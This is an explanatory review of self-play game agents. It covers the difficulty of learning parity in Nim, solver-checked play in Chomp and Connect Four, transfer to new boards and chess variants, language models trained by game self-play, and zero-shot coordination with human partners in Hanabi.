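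Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same legal moves in every position. Chess and Go are not impartial, because each player has their own pieces. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number. If the Grundy number is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play.

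### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. An agent can be a champion even if it plays well in only some positions, as long as it can always steer the game into them.

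Suppose the board has one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of 2. Every remaining heap then has one counter, so neither player has a choice that matters and the first player wins. An agent can become a champion on this board by learning that one move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where the heap of 2 remains and any number of the other heaps have been taken. It should then take both counters from the heap of 2 if an even number of heaps of 1 remain, and one counter if an odd number remain.

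KataGo beats every human player, but it does not meet this definition of a champion, because adversaries have beaten it from the normal starting position.

### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style agent for Nim. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. The agent used an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input one item at a time and stores information about earlier items. They chose it because it can in theory calculate whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones.

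Zhou and Riis measured the agent's progress towards champion level by calculating its Elo rating against its own earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. These ratings show whether the agent was improving, but not whether it could beat every opponent. A perfect Nim player is easy to program, and games against one would have been a more direct test.

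The test for expert level used the networks without search. The policy network counted as correct if its most probable move was a winning one, and the value network if it predicted the right winner. The test covered every position on the five-heap board and 10,000 random positions on each larger board. With seven heaps, the policy network was hardly better than choosing moves at random.

The table gives the value network's results. The last column, which can be calculated from the nim-sum, is the score a program would get by always predicting a win for the player to move.

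| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare the results with a coin toss, which would score 50 per cent. But most Nim positions are wins for the player to move, so unless they balanced the test positions, the 90 per cent score on five heaps is no evidence that the network had learned the nim-sum. The network correctly classified the position after the best first move as lost for the opponent, so it did not predict a win every time. Separate scores for won and lost positions would show how much it had learned.

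The test positions also differ from the training distribution. In a self-play game, the winner and loser take turns, so about half of the positions are labelled as wins. But more than 90 per cent of all possible positions are wins.

Individual positions show the difference between the two levels of mastery more clearly. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of 9. If a player instead cuts the heap of 7 to 5, the opponent can win by taking seven counters from the heap of 9, but the network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. After more than four million simulations, the search had visited the winning move only about nine times. The value network presumably also gave the wrong value to the position after that move, because a good value would have led to more visits. The position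 is only one move from the start, but an agent that always opens with the right move never reaches it.

Search did correct the policy network in one six-heap position. The winning move had 0.29 per cent of the visits after 1,024 simulations, but 53.7 per cent after 65,536 and 99.1 per cent after four million. At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network gave all moves similar probabilities and the value network rated the resulting positions as about even. Four million simulations did not reveal a winning move. (The paper lists taking seven from the heap of 9 as one of the three winning moves, but the nim-sum shows that the player should take three.)

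### Parity or too few positions?

Zhou and Riis think the main problem is parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. When the heap sizes are written in binary, each digit of the nim-sum gives the parity of the ones in that column. Neural networks usually learn from features that are partly informative on their own. Someone who sees half a chessboard with an extra white queen can reasonably guess that White is winning. But if one heap in Nim is covered, the visible heaps give no clue about whether the position is lost, because that depends on whether the covered heap equals the nim-sum of the others.

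Errors in self-play make parity harder to learn. If a player loses from a winning position, the game's result gives that position the wrong label. In a separate 2023 experiment, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of moderately long lists.

To test the simpler explanation that self-play reaches too few positions, the researchers replaced the networks with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. A table cannot generalise to positions missing from its training. With the same training on five heaps, the table's policy accuracy reached about 80 per cent, roughly twice the network's. Self-play must therefore have reached most of the five-heap positions often enough for the table to learn from them, and the network learned poorly from this experience.

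This result does not establish why accuracy fell to the level of guessing with seven heaps. If training consisted of 500 rounds of 100 games, with games about as long as random ones, the agent met each five-heap position about 130 times on average. With seven heaps, the average was about 1.2, and since games often repeat the same openings, the agent probably never met many of the positions. The researchers did not report a table for this board. Too little experience and the difficulty of parity may both have contributed.

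In a second control experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves first. The same type of network learned this within ten rounds of training, which shows that the program worked and that the network could read the board. The result is weaker evidence about parity, because "take one counter" is also much simpler than the nim-sum in other ways. A better control would be a game without parity in which the best move is equally hard to find.

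### Showing the network the previous position

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained networks on correct answers instead of through self-play. The dataset contained a million examples, on a board of 20 heaps with up to 15 counters each. In each example, a player had made the nim-sum zero, the opponent had made a random move, and the network had to find a move that restored the nim-sum to zero.

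One network saw only the current position and chose a correct move about 8 per cent of the time. This board has 15 possible nonzero nim-sums, so guessing the nim-sum would give a correct move about 7 per cent of the time if all were equally common. The other network also saw the position before the opponent's move and was correct 99.998 per cent of the time.

The previous position helps because it lets the network use a local rule. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 4. In binary, 5 and 4 differ only in the last digit, so the nim-sum is now 001. The player can restore it to zero by changing the last digit of another heap, for example by cutting the 3 to 2. The network needs to compare only the old and new sizes of the heap that changed, and can ignore the parity of the whole board.

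The network that saw one position failed even though it was trained on correct labels that did not come from self-play, which supports the parity explanation. But the board has about 10²⁴ positions, so the network had to learn a general rule from a tiny fraction of them. Riis reports one training run of each network and does not claim that a network would learn the local rule through self-play.

The rule also works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so an agent cannot use it to find the first winning move or to exploit a position after both players have made mistakes. It therefore meets a champion's needs better than an expert's.

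Even with both positions, the network learned the rule in stages. Its accuracy stayed near 54 per cent for a time before rising again. At one point during this plateau it made 46,206 mistakes on 100,000 test positions, and in all but two of them only the last binary digit was wrong.

Riis also proves a limit on certain simplified networks that have a fixed number of layers and whose units can each be activated by a small, fixed number of inputs, however large the board. Such a network can be turned into an AC⁰ circuit, which has a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates and grows only moderately with the size of the input. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits cannot calculate parity for inputs of every length. This matters for Nim because, on the board with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1 or 0, the right number of counters to take from the heap of 2 depends on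 whether the number of heaps of 1 is odd or even.

This proof does not apply to most ordinary networks, and Riis does not claim that it explains their failures. It also does not cover the LSTM in the earlier experiments. A network that reads the heaps one at a time can keep a running nim-sum with a simple update after each heap, so the LSTM could probably have represented the right strategy, but it did not learn it in training.

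### Chomp and Connect Four

In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with every remaining square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses. Chomp is also impartial, but on most rectangular boards nobody knows a simple rule like the nim-sum. On a small board, a computer can find the Grundy number of every position by working backwards from the end of the game. A position's Grundy number is the smallest non-negative integer that is not the Grundy number of any position the player can move to. For example, if the possible moves lead to positions with Grundy numbers 0, 1 and 3, the position's number is 2.

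Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used this calculation to check an AlphaZero-style agent's moves in Chomp. They also checked moves in Connect Four, using an exact solver that gives winning moves a positive score, drawing moves zero and losing moves a negative score, with higher scores for faster wins and slower losses. A move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake, so the results slightly understate how often the agent preserves a win.

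They compared standard AlphaZero with two modified versions. One saw the last three positions instead of one, following Riis's idea, and the researchers tested it only on Chomp. The other had an additional term in its loss:

total loss = policy loss + value loss + λ · auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss is large when the network gives a low probability to the solver's best moves, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The solver did not take part in the search or choose the agent's moves. Each version played 60 games against itself across three training runs, and also chose moves in positions reached by random play.

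| Game | Version | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in games | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| | Three positions | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| | Auxiliary loss | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| | Three positions | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| | Auxiliary loss | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
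| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| | Auxiliary loss | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard agent's first move was wrong in every game. In the sample games it played better once few squares remained, when search can reach the end of the game. It played perfectly in sample games on square boards, but square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

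The auxiliary version on the 10×11 board looks like a champion that is not an expert. It made no mistakes in 60 complete games, but chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. Even its status as a champion is uncertain, because it played only against itself, and a different opponent could have led it into positions it handled badly.

The success of the auxiliary loss suggests that the network could represent good play in Chomp but that ordinary self-play did not give it good enough training targets. Because the solver supplied the answers, this success does not show that self-play alone can produce perfect play. Kong and colleagues also found that game results could be misleading. In 14.4 per cent of the lost Connect Four positions that the standard agent met, the losing side went on to win because its opponent later made a mistake. On the 9×10 Chomp board the figure was only 3.1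 per cent, and it rose to 14 per cent with the auxiliary loss even though play improved. Misleading results therefore cannot fully explain the poor play.

Training was also very short. The Chomp agents learned from 7,000 games and the Connect Four agents from 14,000, whereas AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million. The training losses had largely levelled off, which suggests a little more training would not have helped much, but the study can't show what a far longer run would achieve.

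Showing the agent three positions did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes one heap, while a move in Chomp can remove a large area and leave no simple difference to copy. Riis's network also had correct answers and a previous position with a nim-sum of zero, but the Chomp agent had neither guarantee.

The Chomp results also weaken Zhou and Riis's claim that the difficulties of Nim extend naturally to other impartial games. Every Chomp position is equivalent to some Nim heap, but finding the size of that heap can be hard, and doing so need not involve parity. Riis later wrote that not every impartial game contains a hard parity problem.

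### Starting from stored positions

If self-play reaches too few positions, one remedy is to start more games from other positions, as Zahavy and colleagues did with chess puzzles. Go-Exploit, Trudeau and Bowling's variant of AlphaZero, draws its starting positions at random from an archive, so nobody has to choose them.

Trudeau and Bowling tried filling the archive with positions from the program's earlier games, and also tried adding positions that the search examined but neither player reached. These added positions can include the consequences of moves that the agent wrongly rejects, which ordinary self-play would rarely test. Go-Exploit also samples its first few moves from each new starting position, so it explores late in the game as well as in the opening.

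In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than standard AlphaZero. It had a higher average win rate against fixed opponents over the same number of training steps and did better in direct matches. It learned faster with its own choice of starting positions than with KataGo's, and adding KataGo's other improvements helped further.

These results show that the choice of starting positions matters, but a higher win rate does not mean perfect play. Kong and colleagues did not include Go-Exploit in their comparison. Training it on seven-heap Nim would be a good test of the two explanations. If the agent visited nearly every position many times and its network still did no better than chance, a lack of experience could not explain the failure.

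### Parity in chess and Go

Zhou and Riis also looked for parity problems in chess, using a strong Leela Chess Zero network. They composed a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim, so that the player who runs out of safe pawn moves loses. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 per cent and the winning move only 20.7 per cent. But the value network gave the winning move a 90.3 per cent chance of success, and search corrected the choice after a few visits.

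In another example, from a game against Stockfish 12, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, even after more than a million visits. Its policy network had ranked the winning move second, with 16.5 per cent. This is a serious failure, but Zhou and Riis do not show that it is related to parity.

They say that Leela generally struggles with zugzwang, where a player would be better off not having to move, and with manoeuvres that pass the turn to the opponent. In these positions it can matter whether a player has an odd or even number of spare moves. One composed example isn't enough to establish a general weakness. Researchers could test for one properly by using tablebases to find endgame positions where the result depends on which side has to move, then comparing Leela's error rate in them with its error rate in similar positions where it doesn't.

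Zhou and Riis accept that search usually makes up for the network's mistakes in ordinary chess. Most features of a chess or Go position, such as extra material or a safe group, are also informative on their own, so a network can be useful without being exact. The collapse on seven-heap Nim is therefore weak evidence that agents will fail in the same way at chess or Go.

The distinction between champions and experts also applies beyond Nim and Chomp. KataGo's trouble with rings concerns the safety of connected stones rather than parity, but an amateur can still apply a simple rule in positions that the agent misevaluates. Researchers can measure how common such failures are across the whole game in Nim and Chomp, whereas in full-sized chess and Go they can only search for examples.

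## New board sizes, changed rules and new games

Anyone who can work out a nim-sum can play Nim with any number of heaps, but Zhou and Riis trained a separate agent for each board. Other researchers have asked whether anything an agent learns in one game carries over to another. What they can conclude depends on how much they retrain the agent. Running it in the new game without retraining shows what carries over directly. Retraining it briefly (fine-tuning) shows whether the old game was useful preparation, as long as they also train an agent on the new game alone for comparison. Training a new agent from scratch tests only the learning method, because nothing the old agent learned remains.

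### Larger boards

Many networks cannot run on a board of a different size. Convolutional layers can, because they apply the same weights around every point. The problem is usually a layer at the end of the network that has separate weights for each combination of square and possible move. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, count 4,672 possible moves in AlphaZero's encoding of normal 8×8 chess and 1,225 for a 5×5 version. The last layer of a network trained on one board therefore doesn't fit the other.

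A network can run on boards of any size if it uses the same weights for every square in every layer, including the output layers. This is fairly easy in Go, where a move is a single point. The last layer can score each point from the activations at that point, and the value can come from an average over the whole board. The average needs no weights, whereas a layer with one weight per point would need 361 weights on a 19×19 board and 441 on a 21×21 board.

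A single KataGo network can play on many board sizes. Its self-play training games include a range of sizes up to 19×19, so good play on a 13×13 board is not evidence of transfer to new sizes. A proper test would use boards larger than any in its training and compare its play with that of a network trained at the larger size. KataGo's network can run on such boards, but it may evaluate positions poorly there because larger boards allow larger groups and longer-range connections between them.

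In 2021 Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv built an AlphaZero-style agent with a graph network, which treats the board as a set of points joined by links. According to Rigaux and Kashima, it accepted Othello boards from 5×5 to 16×16 and trained ten times faster than an AlphaZero baseline. It played only Othello and Gomoku (five in a row), where each move is made by choosing a single point.

A chess move connects two squares, so Rigaux and Kashima made each possible move a link in the graph. Their agent, AlphaGateau, stores a list of numbers h for each square and g for each move. Each layer first updates the move from square i to square j:

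new gᵢⱼ = Wᵤhᵢ + Wₑgᵢⱼ + Wᵥhⱼ

The layer then updates each square using a weighted average of the squares and moves linked to it. The weight matrices W are the same for every move. Finally, the network calculates one score per move, plus a single value from a weighted average over the squares. A larger board therefore adds squares and moves but no new weights.

Rigaux and Kashima trained a ten-layer version on 5×5 chess for 100 iterations, then tested it on the normal 8×8 board with 128 search simulations per move. It had an Elo rating of 807, on a scale set so that their own agents averaged about 1,000. Another 100 iterations of training, on 8×8 chess, raised the rating to 1,876. The difference implies that the version trained only on 5×5 chess would score about 0.2 per cent against the retrained one.

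AlphaGateau's training on the 5×5 board still helped it on the full board. A small AlphaZero trained on the full board was rated only 667 after 500 iterations, though it had five layers instead of the original 40 and the researchers had spent little effort on tuning it. They suggest that AlphaGateau had learned general rules of chess, but its input marks which moves are legal and its search follows the real rules, so it had probably learned a rough judgement of which legal moves are good. Some of that judgement was wrong for the larger board. In one sample game, AlphaGateau seemed to undervalue a knight, perhaps because knights have less room on a 5×5 board.

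It is less clear whether starting on the small board saved any training. The network's rating rose to 1,181 within a couple of iterations on the full board, but after 100 iterations it was only about equal to the rating of a five-layer AlphaGateau trained for 100 iterations on 8×8 chess alone. A fairer comparison would use another ten-layer network trained only on the full board. Retraining took more than five and a half days, compared with just over two for the 5×5 stage. Each result comes from a single training run.

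### AlphaZero and nine new rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to explore nine small changes to the rules of chess. One variant forbids castling, another makes stalemate a win, and "torpedo" chess lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere. The DeepMind team trained a new network from scratch for each variant, with the same settings and a million training steps.

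A rule change can alter the value of a move even when the position looks the same. In the variant where pawns advance only one square at a time, Black can safely move a knight to a square where, in normal chess, White could attack two knights at once by advancing a pawn two squares. An agent trained only on normal chess might reject this good move.

The rule changes also affected White's advantage from moving first. With one second per move, White scored 51.8 per cent in normal chess and 56.8 per cent in torpedo chess. With a minute per move, these figures fell to 50.8 and 54.0 per cent, and draws became more common in every variant. Tomašev and colleagues had no strong players of the new games to compare the networks with, so they assumed that the networks were about equally strong and relied on Kramnik to assess the quality of play.

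These results show that AlphaZero is a general method, but each network played under the rules it was trained on. To measure transfer, researchers could run the normal-chess network under each new rule and play it against the network trained for that rule. AlphaZero's move encoding already includes queen-like moves from every square, so the normal-chess network could represent nearly all the new pawn moves unchanged.

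### A chess transformer on odd positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested one network on changed games without retraining it. Their 270-million-parameter transformer is a comparison case because it learned by imitating Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions from Lichess games, not by self-play. It plays without search.

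Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as two queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They could therefore be certain that the training distribution contained no such positions, whereas Zahavy and colleagues could only infer this for the Penrose positions. The program also doesn't block illegal moves, so researchers can test whether it follows the rules separately from how well it plays.

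| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
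| Kings, rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network had clearly learned more about how pieces move than it could have by memorising familiar positions. All its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were moves of pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king to check. It made this mistake in only four of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

The figures for move quality are harder to interpret. Puzzles usually have one good move, but agreement with Stockfish understates the quality of play in positions with several, as those with 15 knights probably have. Agreement can also overstate quality when there are few moves to choose from. A Chess960 starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and neither Stockfish nor the network advanced a pawn by one square, which leaves about 12. Choosing among those at random would match one of Stockfish's top ten moves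 83 per cent of the time, so the network's 88.8 per cent is only slightly better than chance. Its 22.7 per cent agreement with Stockfish's first choice is much better than the 8 per cent expected by chance. Centipawn loss, which Pleiss and colleagues used, would be a better measure for all these positions.

Complete games give a clearer result. The network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. In normal chess it finished third of the six players, 214 Elo points above Stockfish's level 1. In Chess960 it finished fifth, 24 points below level 1. Its results dropped even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network didn't have to handle the unfamiliar opening itself.

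The drop almost disappeared against people and bots on Lichess. The network was rated 1,550 in normal chess, better than 48.5 per cent of players, and 1,571 in Chess960, better than 42.9 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, which help them less in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. A comparison with human opponents can therefore hide a loss of skill if the opponents lose skill too.

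Horde changes the game much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network was rated 1,178, higher than only 8.4 per cent of players. Against an engine built for chess variants, it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues interpret its better results as Black as a sign that it adapted to the new objective. But the network's input doesn't include the objective, and capturing undefended pieces is usually good in normal chess too, so the network may have kept playing normal chess, with a habit of capturing that also helps Black in Horde.

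### How the value of a strategy changes

An agent may do poorly in a variant because it learned the wrong lesson from the original game, or because a lesson that is correct in the original game is wrong in the variant. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan (2026) study how the value of strategies changes across seven chess variants. Their agents use different combinations of 11 strategic features and play one another in tournaments. The researchers measure each feature's importance by its Banzhaf index, which is usually defined as the average change in results when the feature is added to each possible combination of the others.

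Six of the 11 features helped in some variants and hurt in others, and the most important feature was different in five of the seven variants. If a player won by losing every piece, for example, an agent that valued its pieces highly would do worse than one that gave them no value.

Gu and Yuan also trained a simple learning agent on one variant and then had it start another with what it had learned, for all 42 ordered pairs. This helped when the two games had similar structures and reliably hurt when the first game had the opposite objective. The language model GPT-4o, which had only descriptions of the rules, was almost no better than chance at ranking the features. The learning agents combine features that researchers chose, so the results describe differences between games and don't show how well a network like AlphaZero's would transfer.

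### Taking moves away from one player

A rule change can also affect only one player. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to remove legal actions from one player in small poker games and on simple grids. The adversary could remove one action at each decision, and the player did not know it was missing.

Kujur compared three forms of training in Leduc poker. Without any removal, the player gained an average of 0.05 units per hand. When the removal began only at the test, the player lost 0.58. An existing agent that kept training under the removal lost 2.65, and an agent trained from scratch with the same final restrictions lost 2.71.

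The restricted player's losses grew with more training, but this may be because the same agent also plays the opponent's side and can learn to exploit the restrictions. Kujur describes the larger losses as a failure to adapt. But an agent that had not trained on the normal game did just as badly, which suggests that the restricted game itself is very unfavourable to that player. Calculating the best possible result under the restrictions would show which explanation is right, but Kujur doesn't report that result.

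A player can have very little room to adapt in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. In one case, the adversary forced a player with the lowest card to call a bet, which loses two chips, while folding loses only one. It also forced a player with the highest card to fold. Each of the player's six decisions had only two options, so once the adversary had restricted all six, the player had no choices left and learning could not have helped.

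The player's results depended more on which actions were removed than on how many. On a grid where it had to reach a goal without being caught, it normally scored about 0.7. It scored about the same when it could never move up, because it found another route, but its score fell to −0.58 when the adversary chose which move to remove in each position. In Leduc poker, removing actions at the same number of randomly chosen decisions reduced the loss from 2.32 units to 1.03.

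### Language models trained by self-play

Language models are not tied to a fixed board size because they read positions and write moves as text. One model can attempt any game described to it. Researchers have therefore trained language models by self-play on simple games, then tested them on other games and on reasoning problems.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. One model plays both sides, writing out some reasoning before each move. The reward R is the game's result, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as AlphaZero's. Training makes a player's responses more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, where

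A = R − b

and b is the running average result for that side of that game. If the first player averages 0.4 at tic-tac-toe, a win gives A = 0.6 and a loss gives −1.4, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without this adjustment, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and its test scores fell. Unlike AlphaZero, it does no tree search and starts with everything it learned from human text.

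The table shows average percentage scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
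| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation in every case, but the gain depended heavily on the starting model. The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may have taught the base models to write complete, step-by-step answers, a skill the other two already had.

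The game results support this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5 per cent. The base model probably did poorly mainly because many of its answers were not usable moves. Across three games absent from the self-play training, it won 19 per cent on average, while the model after self-play won 72 per cent. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 66 per cent of these games without any self-play. On the three games used in training, the instruction-tuned model won 49 per cent and the self-play model won 47 per cent.

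Liu and colleagues argue that self-play works because the opponent keeps improving. Models trained against random players collapsed, and those trained against a fixed language model stopped improving earlier. This is reasonable evidence that the opponent matters. They also point out that the self-play model kept winning 50 to 52 per cent of games against recent versions of itself, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half.

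The new games were absent only from the self-play stage. Each model had already learned from a huge amount of text that probably included mathematics problems and discussions of common games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly address this by having a language model write new games. A second model independently implements each game from its description, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions give different results. The collection has 29 families of games, 26 of them new, with 336 variants that change the rules, the size or only the notation.

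Li and colleagues first trained the smaller model to imitate the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself. The smaller model then trained by self-play. As a control, they trained other copies of the smaller model to imitate the larger model's correct answers to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. The table gives average scores on 13 tests, in per cent.

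| Starting model | Before | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, games | Games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the gain came from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points, and ordinary problems gave nearly as large a gain as games. The small model's own self-play added the other 2.4 points. Across the four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues selected which self-play checkpoint to report but always used the final imitation checkpoint.

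The larger model's written reasoning mattered far more than its moves. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 28.8 per cent, well below its starting score. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while keeping the number of recorded games constant, raised the average score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 54 game variants that were absent from its training, which had included other variants from the same families. It played best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size with ordinary instruction training. It won 39.7 per cent of the series after imitation and 42.5 per cent after self-play. A version trained only on SPIRAL's three games improved more, from 26.7 to 33.5 per cent, but remained weaker. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had neither kind of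 game training, won more than half of the series against both versions.

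## Human partners and opponents absent from training

Even when the board and rules stay the same, people make choices that an agent's copies rarely made in self-play, and these choices lead to positions that were rare in its training games. AlphaZero and KataGo beat people anyway, but agents trained in a similar way for cooperative games often play badly with human partners.

### Safe play and conventions

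Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small examples to show how a human's mistake affects an agent differently in competitive and cooperative games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but its human opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that earns 8 points if its human partner replies correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

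In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a perfect player will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Trained agents only approximate perfect play, so they can still lose on average to some opponents, as KataGo did to adversaries. But an agent can benefit from an opponent's ordinary mistakes without knowing that opponent's habits.

In a cooperative game, an agent that plays perfectly with one partner can fail completely with another. Suppose two players each press one of two buttons without communicating, and score a point if they press the same one. They score every time if both always press left or both always press right. Self-play settles on one of the buttons by chance, so two agents trained separately have an even chance of having settled on different buttons, in which case they never score together. More self-play would not help, because each agent already scores every time with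 its own copy.

A choice that works only because the partner makes a matching one is called a convention. To find out how much agents depend on private conventions, researchers train several of them separately and pair them up, which is known as cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score of agents A and B as

XP(A, B) = ½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

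Here J is the pair's average score in the game, and the small numbers show who moves first. A training method's cross-play score is the average of J over all pairs of different agents, and its self-play score is the average when each agent plays with a copy of itself. In the button game, the self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is 0.5.

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to complete five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

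Hints are limited, so agents learn to give them extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. A partner from another training run would have no reason to read it that way.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the effect with twelve agents per training method, from three random starts for each of four network designs. Their basic method was SAD, a strong form of self-play for Hanabi. In some versions, labelled "card prediction" in the table, the network also had to predict whether each of its own cards was playable.

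| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary SAD agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but were nearly useless when paired with one another. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

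Other-play is a change to the training that makes such conventions fail. It looks for the policy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Suppose the button game has a third button, which pays only 0.9 when both players press it. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the two better buttons. Other-play randomly swaps the labels of those two for one player, so an agent that always presses left now averages 0.5. The third button keeps its label and pays 0.9 every time, so agents trained apart will all choose it. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a version with ten levers. But in the original game with two equal buttons, other-play cannot help, because nothing in the rules distinguishes them.

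In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the colours, which have 120 possible orders. If each player sees the colours in a different random order, a convention such as "blue means play the first card" no longer works, but one that treats all colours alike still can. One agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner in its group.

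A single agent like this can greatly lower the average. When Hu and colleagues left out the worst of the twelve agents trained with card prediction alone, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 21.09, which implies that the omitted agent averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. By the same calculation, the worst agent trained with both methods averaged about 20 points, so combining the methods raised the worst agent's score as well as the overall average.

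### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 cases, lower in three and the same in two.

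The other-play agent was clearly the better partner, but neither agent was reliable. Teams lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues counted the points scored before the last life was lost. Under the rule described in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), such games score zero, which would have capped the average scores at 13.75 and 3.75, respectively.

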